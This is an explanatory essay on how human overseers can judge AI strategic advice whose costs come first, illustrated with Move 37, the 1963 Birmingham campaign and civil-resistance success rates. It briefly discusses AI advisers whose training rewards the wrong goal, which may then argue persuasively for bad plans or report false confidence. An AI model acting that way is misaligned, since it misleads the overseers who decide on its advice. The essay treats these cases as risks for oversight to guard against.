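# Overseeing AI strategic advice that looks imprudent but may be correct

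## What the overseer decides, and the two ways to be wrong

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system advises a government, a company or a political movement on strategy, the overseer is the person or group that decides whether to act on the advice. The overseer must answer yes, no or not yet. This decision is hardest when the plan looks imprudent because it will do harm now and its benefits may come only later. For example, an AI adviser might tell a company to stop selling its most profitable product a year before the replacement is ready, or tell a union to strike in the month when its strike fund is lowest. Either proposal could be a blunder or the best move available, and it can be hard to tell which when the overseer has to decide.

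An early-cost plan has visible costs at the start and uncertain benefits later. In a prudence veto, the overseer rejects a plan because its near-term costs or risks look too high, regardless of its possible later benefits. Such a veto may prevent a disaster, or it may be a false veto, in which the overseer rejects a plan that would have turned out better than the alternative. The opposite error is a false approval, in which the overseer accepts a plan that turns out worse than the alternative.

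| | The plan would beat the alternative | The plan would do worse than the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer approves** | Correct approval: costs first, then a net gain | False approval: costs first, then a visible failure with a name attached |
| **Overseer vetoes** | False veto: the gain never arrives, and usually nobody can show that it would have | Correct veto: the harm never arrives, and usually nobody can show that either |

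The word "alternative" matters in both definitions because doing nothing has downsides too, and a plan that goes badly may still have been better than drifting. The labels also describe how things turned out, which is weak evidence of how well anyone reasoned. If an overseer approves ten plans, each with a 70 percent chance of beating the alternative, about three will end up as false approvals, and approving all ten may still have been right. "Not yet" is a real third answer when waiting brings information and does little harm, but it is a veto if the opportunity closes in the meantime.

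### Why only one of the errors shows

The overseer can't tell the two cells in the bottom row apart, because rejected plans are never carried out and produce no results. Approved plans, in the top row, eventually do produce results. But an early-cost plan incurs its costs whether or not it is working, so for a while the overseer can't tell a good approval from a bad one either.

Drug regulators have faced the same two errors for decades. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts far too much weight on approving a drug that kills, compared with withholding a drug that would have saved someone, and that the wish to avoid blame makes the imbalance worse. They report that of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received its most serious warning label and 16 left the market. (Not all of these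 approvals were mistakes, since a drug with a serious warning may still be worth having.) No comparable list exists for good drugs that were never approved. The closest evidence comes from abroad, where at least 29 countries had approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin before the United States did in 2002. That delay is visible only because other governments decided differently, and a company considering a one-off strategy has no other companies in the same position to compare itself with.

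Viscusi and Zeckhauser also give a simple way to write the imbalance down. Suppose a patient survives with probability $s$ without the drug. The drug adds $i$ to that probability through its benefits and subtracts $r$ through its side effects. A decision-maker who gives deaths caused by the drug an extra weight $w$ values taking it at

$$s + i - wr.$$

With $w = 1.5$, a drug with a 15 percent chance of saving the patient and a 10 percent chance of killing them breaks even, because 0.15 equals 1.5 times 0.10. With $w = 1$, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer, the same drug is a net gain of five percentage points. Many vetoes on grounds of prudence imply a $w$ well above 1 that nobody has stated. There can be good reasons for a high $w$, for instance when the early harms fall on people who never agreed to bear them. But an overseer who has not stated $w$ cannot defend it or notice when it has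 gradually risen to 5.

A fixed level of caution can be too strict in some cases and too lax in others, depending on how bad the alternative is. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what chance of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept, given how much harm each disease does. The conventional figure is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in the analysis, the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, so the usual standard was too strict. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was too lax.

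Fear of blame affects managers as well as regulators. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) describes a survey of 950 public-sector managers about defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the option that looks best for a safer one that protects the manager. A punishing attitude to mistakes and a lack of open communication encouraged such decisions. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) estimated that the forgone opportunities were worth 10.8 percent of annual revenue in the one large organisation they studied. They call this a first estimate, and it should be treated as one, because valuing opportunities that nobody took means guessing how they would have turned out.

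Adding reviewers reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares hierarchies with "polyarchies", in which several people can each approve a project on their own. Polyarchies accept more bad projects, while hierarchies reject more good ones. For example, suppose each reviewer independently approves 80 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones. If two reviewers must both agree, 64 percent of good plans and 9 percent of bad plans get through. If either can approve alone, the figures are 96 and 51 percent. An organisation that requires another signature after every embarrassing failure will approve fewer bad plans but veto more good ones, and it will see only the drop in bad approvals.

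Then there is the effect on what the overseer comes to believe. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works through the "hot stove effect": people go back to options they overrate and find out their mistake, but they avoid options they underrate and so never do. In Denrell's example a learner tries an option whose true average payoff is zero. After two tries, the learner takes ten more if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. Then the learner averages everything, which sounds perfectly fair. With $k$ first tries, $h$ further tries after a good start, $l$ after a bad one, and payoffs that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected final average is

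$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}.$$

For the numbers above and $\sigma = 1$, the bias is −0.141, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative average for an option that is worth zero. This happens because ten further tries dilute a lucky start, but a learner with an unlucky start makes only one more try, which barely dilutes it. A veto is the extreme case, where $l = 0$. A bad start then means no more tries, and the bias grows to −0.235. Denrell shows that learners who weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule are right on average, but that most of them still finish too pessimistic in the standard bell-curve case.

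Early-cost plans should fare worse than the options Denrell describes, because their first returns are costs by design, whereas his first tries are at least fair samples of the option. An overseer who judges all such plans by their opening months, and then stops approving them, will have collected plenty of accurate evidence that seems to support a false conclusion. Researchers who study decision records call the underlying problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases somebody approved.

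### Move 37 and what it leaves out

The standard example of an AI move that looked wrong and was right comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Professional commentators took the 37th move of the second game for a mistake, and Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. A professional with a veto over AlphaGo's moves would quite possibly have blocked this one, and nobody would have learned that it was right.

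Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, apply the lesson to war. They expect military AI to propose plans that commanders find reckless, and they compare the commander's position with that of William Tecumseh Sherman in 1863. Ulysses S. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines behind and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman expected a catastrophe but obeyed, and the city fell. The parallel captures how the decision feels, but it provides very little evidence about how often to approve such plans, because Vicksburg and Move 37 are famous for having worked. Sherman had also known Grant for a long time, so he had more than the plan itself to judge by.

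The same Go match also includes a clear mistake by AlphaGo and a move that is hard to judge. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a plain error. In NPR's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), Hassabis explains that AlphaGo put its chances of winning at around 70 percent when it made the mistake, and that this estimate collapsed only at move 87. An overseer who had asked AlphaGo how sure it was at the time would have been falsely reassured. The rarity of a move was no guide either, since Google gave Lee's winning move the same 1 in 10,000 chance as Move 37. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that, according to Hassabis in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game, but a player can win despite a bad move, so the result doesn't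 show whether the move was good.

All of this happened in about the easiest setting an overseer could have, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and the organisers expected each game to last only four or five hours. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI systems to pursue only plans whose value an overseer can foresee, argues that Move 37 was very good because Go's reward is perfectly specified. Where the measure of success might be wrong, a baffling strategy may be a good one that humans never discovered or a bad one that happens to score well. The paper adds that humans cannot in general count on being able to tell which it is.

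Suppose an AI adviser is asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list, and it proposes closing the referral office for three months so that staff can clear the backlog. There will be complaints at first, but then the list will get shorter, whether staff work through the backlog or sick people give up trying to join it. The chart that goes to the hospital's board is the same in both cases. Most goals in politics and business have this problem, and their results take years to arrive, by which time a recession or an election has also affected them.

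There may be no agreed standard for calling one side mistaken. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models strategy as a field in which reasonable people start with different beliefs and can still disagree after seeing the same information. An overseer can therefore dislike a plan without having found an error in it. Gans's thought experiment also assumes, without testing it, that an AI will be credible where data are plentiful and struggle for credibility where decisions depend on judgement, but the point about disagreement holds without that assumption.

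### Civil resistance as a test case

Studying the problem properly requires plans that looked imprudent at the time, went ahead, and now have known results. Civil resistance, which is organised struggle by unarmed people through protest, strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate, provides examples. The harm comes early and is easy to see, since participants lose wages, go to jail, and are sometimes injured or killed. The concession or change of government they hope for comes later, if at all. Scholars have catalogued many campaigns and their outcomes, so we can study how often such plans succeed. Sensible people who sympathised with the goal also often opposed the method in writing before the outcome was known.

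Those written objections are unusually valuable because they are prudence vetoes from people who mostly lacked the power to enforce them. The campaign went ahead anyway, so its outcome is on record, whereas the outcome of a vetoed plan is normally unknown. However, campaigns that organisers talked themselves out of, or that collapsed before anyone noticed, are much less likely to appear in the record.

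The main limit is that people, not AIs, devised these plans. The lessons for the overseer still apply: how near-term harms weigh on a cautious mind, which objections held up, and what anyone could have checked beforehand. The lessons about the adviser apply less well. The leader of a march usually shares its dangers and has a reputation among those who follow, and the marchers can refuse to come. An AI adviser doesn't risk jail, its training may have rewarded it for something slightly different from what the overseer wants, and it can argue fluently for a bad plan as easily as for a good one. So a history of successful civil resistance is no reason to trust an AI that recommends sacrifice.

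The overseer first puts the plan into a form that someone can check and finds the base rate, meaning how often similar plans have succeeded. Next, the overseer tests the mechanism that is supposed to turn the early loss into a later gain. The overseer then examines the adviser's record and their own before deciding how much doubt should be enough for a veto. Finally, the overseer asks what the AI will learn from the verdict if developers use it for training.

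## Getting the plan in a form that can be judged: Birmingham, 1963

An overseer who has only heard the case for a plan with early losses can judge little besides how well the adviser argued. To judge the plan itself, the overseer needs a written version, finished before the decision, that covers seven things.

| The adviser writes down | This guards against |
|---|---|
| The goal, with a date | Claiming credit later for a result nobody was aiming at |
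| The steps, and the fallback if one fails | A hope presented as a plan |
| The mechanism by which each early cost should produce a later gain | Treating sacrifice as progress in itself |
| Dated forecasts with probabilities | A plan that no event could count against |
| Who bears the costs, and whether they agreed to | Spending other people's safety |
| The best alternative, including waiting | Comparing the plan with an alternative picked for being bad |
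| The signs that would show the plan is failing | Carrying on because so much has already been lost |

The forecasts need to cover more than the early losses. If a company withdraws its main product before the replacement is ready, a forecast that revenue will fall by 30 percent in the first quarter will come true whether or not the plan is working, so it doesn't test the plan. A forecast, with 70 percent confidence, that a fifth of existing customers will order the replacement by June is much more useful, because it will probably turn out wrong if the plan is failing. An adviser who writes both the plan and the alternative can easily make the alternative look weak, so someone who opposes the plan should write the alternative.

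A completed form gives the overseer claims that later events can contradict. It is no evidence that the plan is good, because an AI can fill in all seven boxes fluently in seconds.

### The form as of 3 April 1963

In 1963 Birmingham, Alabama, had about 340,000 people, 40 percent of them Black, and a reputation as the most segregated city in the United States, according to the encyclopedia entry *Birmingham Protests*. On 3 April the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by Martin Luther King Jr., and a local group led by the minister Fred Shuttlesworth began sit-ins at the city's whites-only lunch counters. Enough documents survive to fill in most of the form as a reviewer might have that month, though some details come from the organisers' later accounts.

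The campaign's goal was clear but had no deadline. In *Birmingham Manifesto*, the campaign's public declaration, Shuttlesworth and Smith (1963) recalled their failed petitions for an end to the city's segregation ordinances and for hiring on merit in city jobs. It is less clear whether the organisers also wanted federal action. According to *Birmingham Protests*, King thought a well-publicised campaign could force President John F. Kennedy to act, but according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963*, the most the organisers could hope for was some local change. A reviewer should have asked the organisers about this, because a campaign can fail at one of these goals and succeed at the other.

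The steps were the best part of the plan. King's chief of staff, Wyatt Tee Walker, wrote them up in seven or eight typed pages that he called "Project C", for confrontation. NNPA's *MLK, Rev. Fred Shuttlesworth and the Private Meetings That Helped Transform Birmingham* lists four stages: small sit-ins with nightly mass meetings, a boycott of downtown shops, mass marches to fill the jails, and finally, if necessary, an influx of supporters from across the country. In the television interview *Wyatt Tee Walker* (1985), Walker recalled counting the stools in three target stores and timing the walk from the church for young and old marchers. He had picked fallback targets in case the police sealed off downtown. He had also studied the local law, so he expected a court order against the marches, which the leaders had already decided to break.

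The mechanism is much harder to establish. Encyclopedia of Alabama says the original plan was for the boycott to hurt merchants in the Easter shopping season, so that they would press the city to repeal its ordinances. It rejects the view of some scholars that the organisers meant to provoke police violence. Walker remembered a different theory, that if the movement was strong and nonviolent, its opponents "would surely do something" that attracted the press and won national sympathy. A reviewer would watch the shops' takings to judge the first plan, but would need to watch the police to judge the second, where calm policing would mean that the plan was failing.

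Walker's account suggests that the second mechanism took shape after the campaign had begun. King told him to find a way to create a confrontation, and Walker answered that he didn't yet know how. On Sunday 7 April about a thousand people gathered to watch about a dozen marchers, the police brought out dogs, and a news agency reported that 1,100 people had marched. Walker then proposed starting the marches later in the day so that onlookers would gather. He gave this account 22 years later, when everybody knew which part of the plan had worked, and he may have remembered events as tidier than they were.

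None of these documents contains a dated forecast or a probability. The closest is Walker's assumption that 300 people would go to jail for at least five days each, with ten or twelve marching a day. A reviewer could have calculated that with twelve arrests a day and five-day stays, 60 people would be in jail at a time, and that the 300 volunteers would run out after 25 to 30 days, around the end of April. Even if all 300 stayed in jail throughout, that would be fewer than half the number police had arrested in Albany, Georgia, in December 1961. So the plan could fill the jails only if the first arrests inspired many more people to volunteer. Walker expected that to happen, and that prediction most needed a number and a date.

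Albany was the obvious evidence against the plan. The SCLC had joined a campaign there against every kind of segregation at once. The King Institute's *Pritchett, Laurie* describes how the police chief had his officers act with restraint and arranged to use jails in nearby cities. In *Chapter 16* of his autobiography, King recalls more than 700 arrests, a settlement that the city did not honour, and a halt to the marches after onlookers threw bottles at the police. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Albany Movement*, King ran out of marchers before Pritchett ran out of jail space, though Black residents of Albany disagreed that their movement had failed. Walker's decision to concentrate on a few stores addressed the Albany campaign's lack of focus, but the Birmingham police could still have copied Pritchett.

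The adult marchers had consented about as fully as anyone can. SCLC staff trained more than 3,000 volunteers over the campaign, and trainees signed a pledge of nonviolence, according to Bhamwiki's *Nonviolence pledge*. Walker shared the danger and didn't expect to see his wife and children again. But bystanders were in danger too. *Rescuing MLK and his Children's Crusade* (Brown-Nagin, 2022) describes the man whom dogs pinned to the ground on 7 April as a 19-year-old bystander with no part in the movement. Once Walker had decided to let crowds gather before each march, the plan relied on bystanders, who had not agreed to take part.

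The best alternative was to wait. On 2 April, the day before the sit-ins began, Albert Boutwell had beaten the police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, in the election for mayor by 7,982 votes. Connor, a fierce segregationist, went to court to keep his post, which left him in charge of the police in the meantime. If the gains were to come through City Hall, it made sense to wait until Connor had gone. But if they depended on brutal policing in front of cameras, waiting would have removed the opponent the plan relied on. A reviewer therefore had to decide how the plan was meant to work before judging whether it was better to wait.

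The box for signs of failure would also have been empty. Volunteer numbers, shop takings and press coverage were easy to track, but nobody seems to have written down what level of any of them would mean calling off the campaign.

With the plan in this form, a reviewer could reasonably have approved the sit-ins and the boycott, where most of the risk fell on trained adults, and asked for more information before approving the mass marches. A short delay would also have been defensible if somebody had set an end date.

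### The clergymen's objections and King's replies

On 12 April, Good Friday, King defied the court order and the police arrested him. The next day a newspaper carried a statement by eight white clergymen, seven Christian and one Jewish, who called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" (Teaching American History, *Letter to Negroes*, 1963). King replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), which answers their points more or less one at a time.

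The clergymen objected mainly to the timing. They saw "days of new hope" after the election and thought extreme measures unjustified. King replied that the organisers had already postponed the campaign for the election and again for the run-off. He wrote that Boutwell, the new mayor, was gentler than Connor but was also a segregationist who would not move without pressure, and that for Black Americans "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". The record available in April favoured King's forecast. According to the King Institute's *Boutwell, Albert*, Boutwell had written the 1956 state law that kept Alabama's schools segregated. The clergymen were right that circumstances had just changed and that Boutwell had not had a chance to do anything. But they didn't write down what he would do or by when, and an overseer should ask for at least that from anyone who recommends waiting.

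They also wanted the matter settled in the courts and by local negotiation. King agreed about negotiation and said that direct action was meant to force it on people who had refused it. The previous autumn, merchants had promised to take down their segregation signs and the organisers had called off protests in return, but most of the signs had stayed up or come back. The courts had a poor record too. Shuttlesworth and Smith listed four cases they had won, but the city had responded to the one about parks by closing almost all its public recreation facilities. The objection was weak on this evidence, but not foolish. Brown-Nagin notes that Thurgood Marshall, the leading civil rights lawyer of the day, also doubted that street protest would secure rights.

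King answered the complaint about outsiders by saying that the SCLC's local affiliate, Shuttlesworth's group, had invited him and that injustice in one place threatens justice everywhere. This addresses the insult but doesn't show that the people of Birmingham had consented to the campaign. Their consent mattered because they would have to live with the results after the SCLC's staff had gone home. The invitation showed only that one local organisation wanted the campaign. Many middle-class Black residents opposed it, and King conceded that the community was divided.

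The argument about breaking the law is moral, and no forecast could settle it. King held that a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority without obeying it itself, or if the people it binds had no vote in making it. A fair law can also be applied unjustly, as when a city refuses parade permits to protect segregation. King held that someone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty. Brown-Nagin recounts that a police inspector later supported the point about permits, testifying at King's trial that the city had not enforced the permit law in 20 years.

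The clergymen's soundest prediction was that the demonstrations would lead to violence, however peaceful the marchers were. Albany had already shown how onlookers might react. King compared the objection to blaming a robbed man for owning the money that tempted the robber. That is a good answer about blame, but the prediction could still be right, and an overseer has to count the harm no matter who is to blame. King's other answer is more useful to an overseer because it compares the plan with the alternative. He warned that without a nonviolent outlet, frustration would lead to much more bloodshed. He could not prove it, and neither side put a probability on its forecast.

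The clergymen also praised the police for their calm. King conceded that officers had been fairly restrained in public, but he described dogs biting unarmed people and officers abusing prisoners in the city jail. Newspapers had reported on the dogs several days before the clergymen published their statement, so on this point the clergymen had ignored evidence they could have checked.

### A new plan, with children in it

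By late April the campaign was close to collapse. Volunteers were dwindling, the press had lost interest, and some of King's advisers suggested that he leave quietly. The campaign would have shown almost any sensible set of failure signs. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Children's Crusade*, King called an emergency meeting on 29 April, where SCLC organiser James Bevel proposed sending schoolchildren out to protest.

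Bevel argued that children had no jobs to lose and that peer pressure would bring them out in large numbers. He recruited athletes and prom queens first, and advertised the event as a "summit meeting" to avoid controversy. King had said earlier that jail was no place for children, and most of the committee opposed the idea, but King let Bevel go ahead with a rally. On the morning of 2 May, the committee advised King to cancel the march. King neither cancelled it nor went to the church where the children were gathering, and around noon Bevel started sending them out.

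Approval of Project C would not have covered the children's march. The march put different people at risk, with a weaker claim to have consented, so it should have been written up and judged separately. Likewise, if an AI adviser revises its plan as events unfold and the revision changes who bears the risks, the plan should go back to the overseer, especially when the original is failing and everyone involved badly wants a rescue.

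Attorney General Robert Kennedy objected on 3 May. According to the news summary on Realtime1960s, he questioned the timing, pointed to the newly elected city government, and called an injured or dead child "a price that none of us can afford to pay". He also warned that refusing equal rights made more turmoil inevitable. His argument about timing had the same weakness as the clergymen's because it relied on the new officials' stated intentions. The Harvard Crimson disagreed with him in an editorial within days, arguing that Black residents had already had nine years of cooling off and that stopping them before they had won anything would risk worse violence later.

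His point about children was partly a forecast, and it was sound. The children were generally between seven and 18. On 3 May Connor's men turned high-pressure hoses and dogs on them, and Brown-Nagin describes children who lost flesh to the force of the water. Audrey Faye Hendricks, aged nine, spent seven days in custody without contact with her parents and feared that the men questioning her would kill her. On 20 May the school superintendent ordered that all 1,080 pupils who had taken part be suspended or expelled. A federal appeal judge reversed the order, but only because the lawyer Constance Baker Motley got the case before him within hours of losing in the lower court. No child died on the marches, but that doesn't show that the risk was small.

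The rest of the objection is moral. Many of the children joined without their parents' knowledge or approval. Bevel thought peer pressure made them good recruits, but it is also a reason to doubt that they chose freely. But segregation was already harming children, who had never agreed to it. In his letter, King describes explaining to his six-year-old daughter why she could not go to an amusement park. Walker had no regrets and thought that six days in jail taught the children more than six months in a segregated school. A 17-year-old can perhaps meaningfully consent to jail, but a nine-year-old cannot. A reviewer could have insisted on a minimum age and a parent's permission, though nobody knows whether enough marchers would have remained.

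### What followed, and how much the campaign caused

Police arrested nearly 1,000 children on 2 May, according to Alabama News Center (2023). Totals for the following days vary widely. *Birmingham Protests* gives about 2,000 arrests by 6 and 7 May, while Walker remembered 4,200 people in jail. The photographs of 3 and 4 May were published around the world, and many Black residents who had opposed using children now supported the young protesters. This is an example of backfire, in which repression strengthens the movement it was meant to crush.

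President Kennedy sent an official, Burke Marshall, to broker a deal. The leaders suspended the demonstrations on 8 May, and on 10 May the two sides agreed that downtown merchants would desegregate lunch counters and other facilities and hire some Black clerical staff, and that a permanent committee of Black and white members would be set up. Shuttlesworth thought the terms too easy to evade. Late on 11 May, bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at the motel the campaign used as its headquarters. Hours of rioting followed, and the president moved troops to nearby bases. On 15 September, Klansmen bombed the Sixteenth Street Baptist Church, from which the children had marched, and killed four girls.

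The clergymen had feared violence on this scale, although it came mostly from the campaign's enemies. Not all of it can be attributed to the campaign, because there had been more than fifty unsolved bombings in Birmingham before 1963, but any judgment of the plan should take it into account. The Civil Rights Movement Archive counts protests in some 115 cities and towns across the South in 1963, more than 20,000 arrests, ten murders and at least 35 bombings.

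There is good evidence that the Birmingham campaign changed national policy, though it comes from the sequence of events and from recordings, because we can't observe 1963 without the campaign. In *Inside the Kennedy White House, 1963*, the historian Kent Germany traces the change through Kennedy's tapes of his own meetings. In February, Kennedy had announced weak measures that addressed discrimination in public accommodations only in areas under federal control. By 20 May, he and his advisers agreed that a general ban was essential, and on 11 June he proposed one on national television. Germany concludes that Birmingham encouraged the administration to revise its plans.

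The campaign's share in the final law is harder to estimate. Kennedy's bill lacked several important parts of the Civil Rights Act that President Lyndon Johnson signed on 2 July 1964, including the ban on job discrimination against women and the commission that enforces equal employment. Members of both parties in Congress shaped what passed. Encyclopedia of Alabama gives the campaign more credit, but it also lists other pressures that followed the May agreement, including demonstrations elsewhere, riots in several cities and embarrassment abroad. Most likely, the campaign did a lot to hasten and strengthen Kennedy's bill, but the Act also depended on much that nobody in Birmingham controlled.

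Gains within the city came more slowly. Boutwell was still opposing school integration later that year, as King had predicted. Birmingham fully desegregated only after the Act passed and the Supreme Court upheld it. A reviewer would have marked the plan a success within ten weeks if the goal they had written down was "a strong federal civil rights bill", but a failure if it was "an end to segregation in Birmingham by the end of 1963".

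Even if the campaign was clearly justified, it cannot show that vetoing plans because they look imprudent is usually wrong. Like Vicksburg and Move 37, Birmingham is famous because it worked. The same leaders had used much the same methods in Albany and, by King's own reckoning, had failed. In the last week of April 1963, Birmingham seemed to be failing too. A reviewer who vetoed both campaigns would have been right once and wrong once, and so would a reviewer who approved both. To find out which policy does better, someone would have to compare their results across many campaigns, chosen without regard to how they ended.

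## How often such plans succeed: the record of civil resistance

The best-known comparison of civil resistance with armed revolt began in 2006, when Erica Chenoweth, who was finishing a doctorate on terrorism, attended a workshop whose readings claimed that civil resistance could work better. Chenoweth was sceptical. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), the argument relied mostly on famous successes such as Poland's Solidarity movement, and Chenoweth kept thinking of failures such as Tiananmen Square and the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Another participant, the political scientist Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the matter.

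Chenoweth and Stephan built a dataset called Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) from encyclopedias, case studies, news reports and other scholars' lists of revolutions. The first version held 323 campaigns. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they concluded that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones. An overseer who knows what the researchers counted can use the data to estimate a base rate for one kind of plan whose drawbacks come before its benefits.

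### What counts as a campaign, and as a success

NAVCO covers maximalist campaigns, which try to remove a national leadership, end an occupation or win territorial independence. To be included, a campaign must have had at least 1,000 participants. In remarks published by Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth adds that it must also have lasted more than a week.

The researchers then classify each campaign as nonviolent or violent by its main method, so a campaign classified as nonviolent can still include some violence. About 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent flank, a fringe that used violence while most participants did not.

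A campaign counts as a success if it reaches its goal within a year of its peak and does so because of the campaign. Harvard Magazine adds the condition that the movement had no material aid from abroad. Researchers must judge in every case whether the campaign caused the outcome, and scholars dispute the definition as a whole. But a shared rule at least stops researchers from using a different standard for each campaign.

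The one-year limit matters a lot for plans whose benefits come late. India's independence movement counts as only a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave. If NAVCO covered reform campaigns, Birmingham would have had a similar problem, since President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act about 14 months after the marches peaked. The limit can also overstate success, because a movement that drives out a dictator counts as successful even if a general seizes power two years later.

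### The success rates, and their fall since 2010

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 by combining NAVCO with a second dataset. The combined list has 628 maximalist campaigns, 325 mainly nonviolent and 303 violent. By the end of 2019, 565 had finished.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
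| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

An overseer who vetoed every such plan because of its early losses would have blocked many successes. About half of the finished nonviolent campaigns achieved a goal as ambitious as bringing down a government. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, find far fewer deaths per head in nonviolent campaigns than in armed revolts. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) describes a study led by Ilker Kalin in which nonviolent campaigns also tended to succeed sooner.

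The success rate for nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010, and reached 65 percent in the 1990s, but since 2010 it has been about a third. In 2022 Chenoweth, using a newer version of NAVCO, found the lowest success rates in more than a century, and in 2025 Harvard Magazine still put the rate below 34 percent.

For a plan proposed now, a success rate of one third is a better starting estimate than one half, because the plan will face today's governments. This estimate is rough. Organisers launched 96 nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, and up to 39 were still going when the decade ended. If the 34 percent figure is based on about 60 finished campaigns, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 22 to 46 percent. The fall from one half is probably too large to be chance, but the sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 31 percent from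 one of 36 percent.

### Why the rate fell

Chenoweth's 2020 article considers three explanations outside the movements. Some regimes may be more entrenched. Governments may have learned to handle protest, for instance by infiltrating a movement and provoking it into violence before it has broad support. The United States has also retreated from promoting democracy.

Chenoweth grants that governments may have learned, but doubts the other two explanations. Observers tend to call a regime immovable until a movement topples it, and then decide it was weak all along, as with Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan. The United States helped install several dictators itself, and campaigns have depended far more on mass participation and defections from the regime than on foreign governments.

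According to the article, changes in the movements are mostly to blame. The average nonviolent campaign involved about 2 percent of the country's population in the 1980s and 2.7 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010, average peak participation has been only 1.3 percent. Movements have also come to rely on marches, which are quick to organise, and to neglect general strikes and other forms of refusal that disrupt the economy more. Organisers can use social media to fill a square within days, but the crowd may have no organisation able to negotiate or to keep going. The share of nonviolent movements with violent flanks also rose from 30–35 percent to more than half.

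By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth had come to regard the decline in defections, especially among security forces, as even more significant than the reliance on street protest. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in it. Since then governments have purged officers of doubtful loyalty, trained the rest to resist such feelings, and sometimes brought in outsiders without friends or family among the protesters, as when Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. Governments have also improved their surveillance. Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* reports Chenoweth's account of a fake Facebook protest in Sudan in 2011, allegedly created by someone in the security services. About 17,000 people signed up, and police arrested some of those who came.

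The figures for armed campaigns support this later emphasis. Guerrillas also lose more often than they used to, and an over-reliance on marches can't explain that. If armed and nonviolent campaigns have both become less successful, stronger or cleverer governments are an obvious common cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because armed campaigns have been losing effectiveness since the 1970s, and many rebel groups lost their foreign sponsors when the Cold War ended.

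Better record-keeping may also account for part of the fall. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn of events that once went unreported. If researchers often missed small, failed protests before 2010, the success rate they recorded for those years is too high. For example, if they missed one failure for every two campaigns they recorded, the true rate would be 33 percent rather than 50 percent, and there would have been no fall. An omission on that scale seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain some of the difference.

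How far a good plan can beat the average depends on which explanation is right. An AI adviser can easily promise strikes as well as marches, training before mobilisation, and strict nonviolent discipline. These features should raise the odds of success well above a third if poor organisation caused the fall in success rates. They will help less if loyal and well-trained security forces caused it, and the overseer should then ask what assumptions about the police the plan depends on.

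### Has it really been 90 percent defeats?

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports on its Ash Center page that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. The page doesn't define defeat or list the movements. The implied success rate of about 10 percent seems hard to reconcile with a rate of about a third.

Counting limited successes as defeats doesn't explain the gap, because the overall success rate of about a third includes only outright successes. The lab's focus on democracy movements doesn't explain it either. Suppose these movements made up 60 percent of all nonviolent campaigns and succeeded 10 percent of the time. The other campaigns would then need a 70 percent success rate for the overall rate to reach 34 percent. That seems unlikely, since many of them sought independence and South Sudan is the only widely recognised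 new state since 2010.

The most likely explanation is that the lab is using a harder test, such as whether the country became a democracy and stayed one. Movements in Egypt and Sudan removed their rulers, but the army later took power in both countries. Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) likewise argue in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that movements can topple dictators but struggle to secure democracy afterwards. They also think that judging a movement by the fate of one leader in one round of protest hides real gains, so a better measure would not lower every movement's score. Chenoweth and Stephan's original study found that nonviolent campaigns were ten times more likely than violent ones to lead to democracy within five years, even when they failed in the short term.

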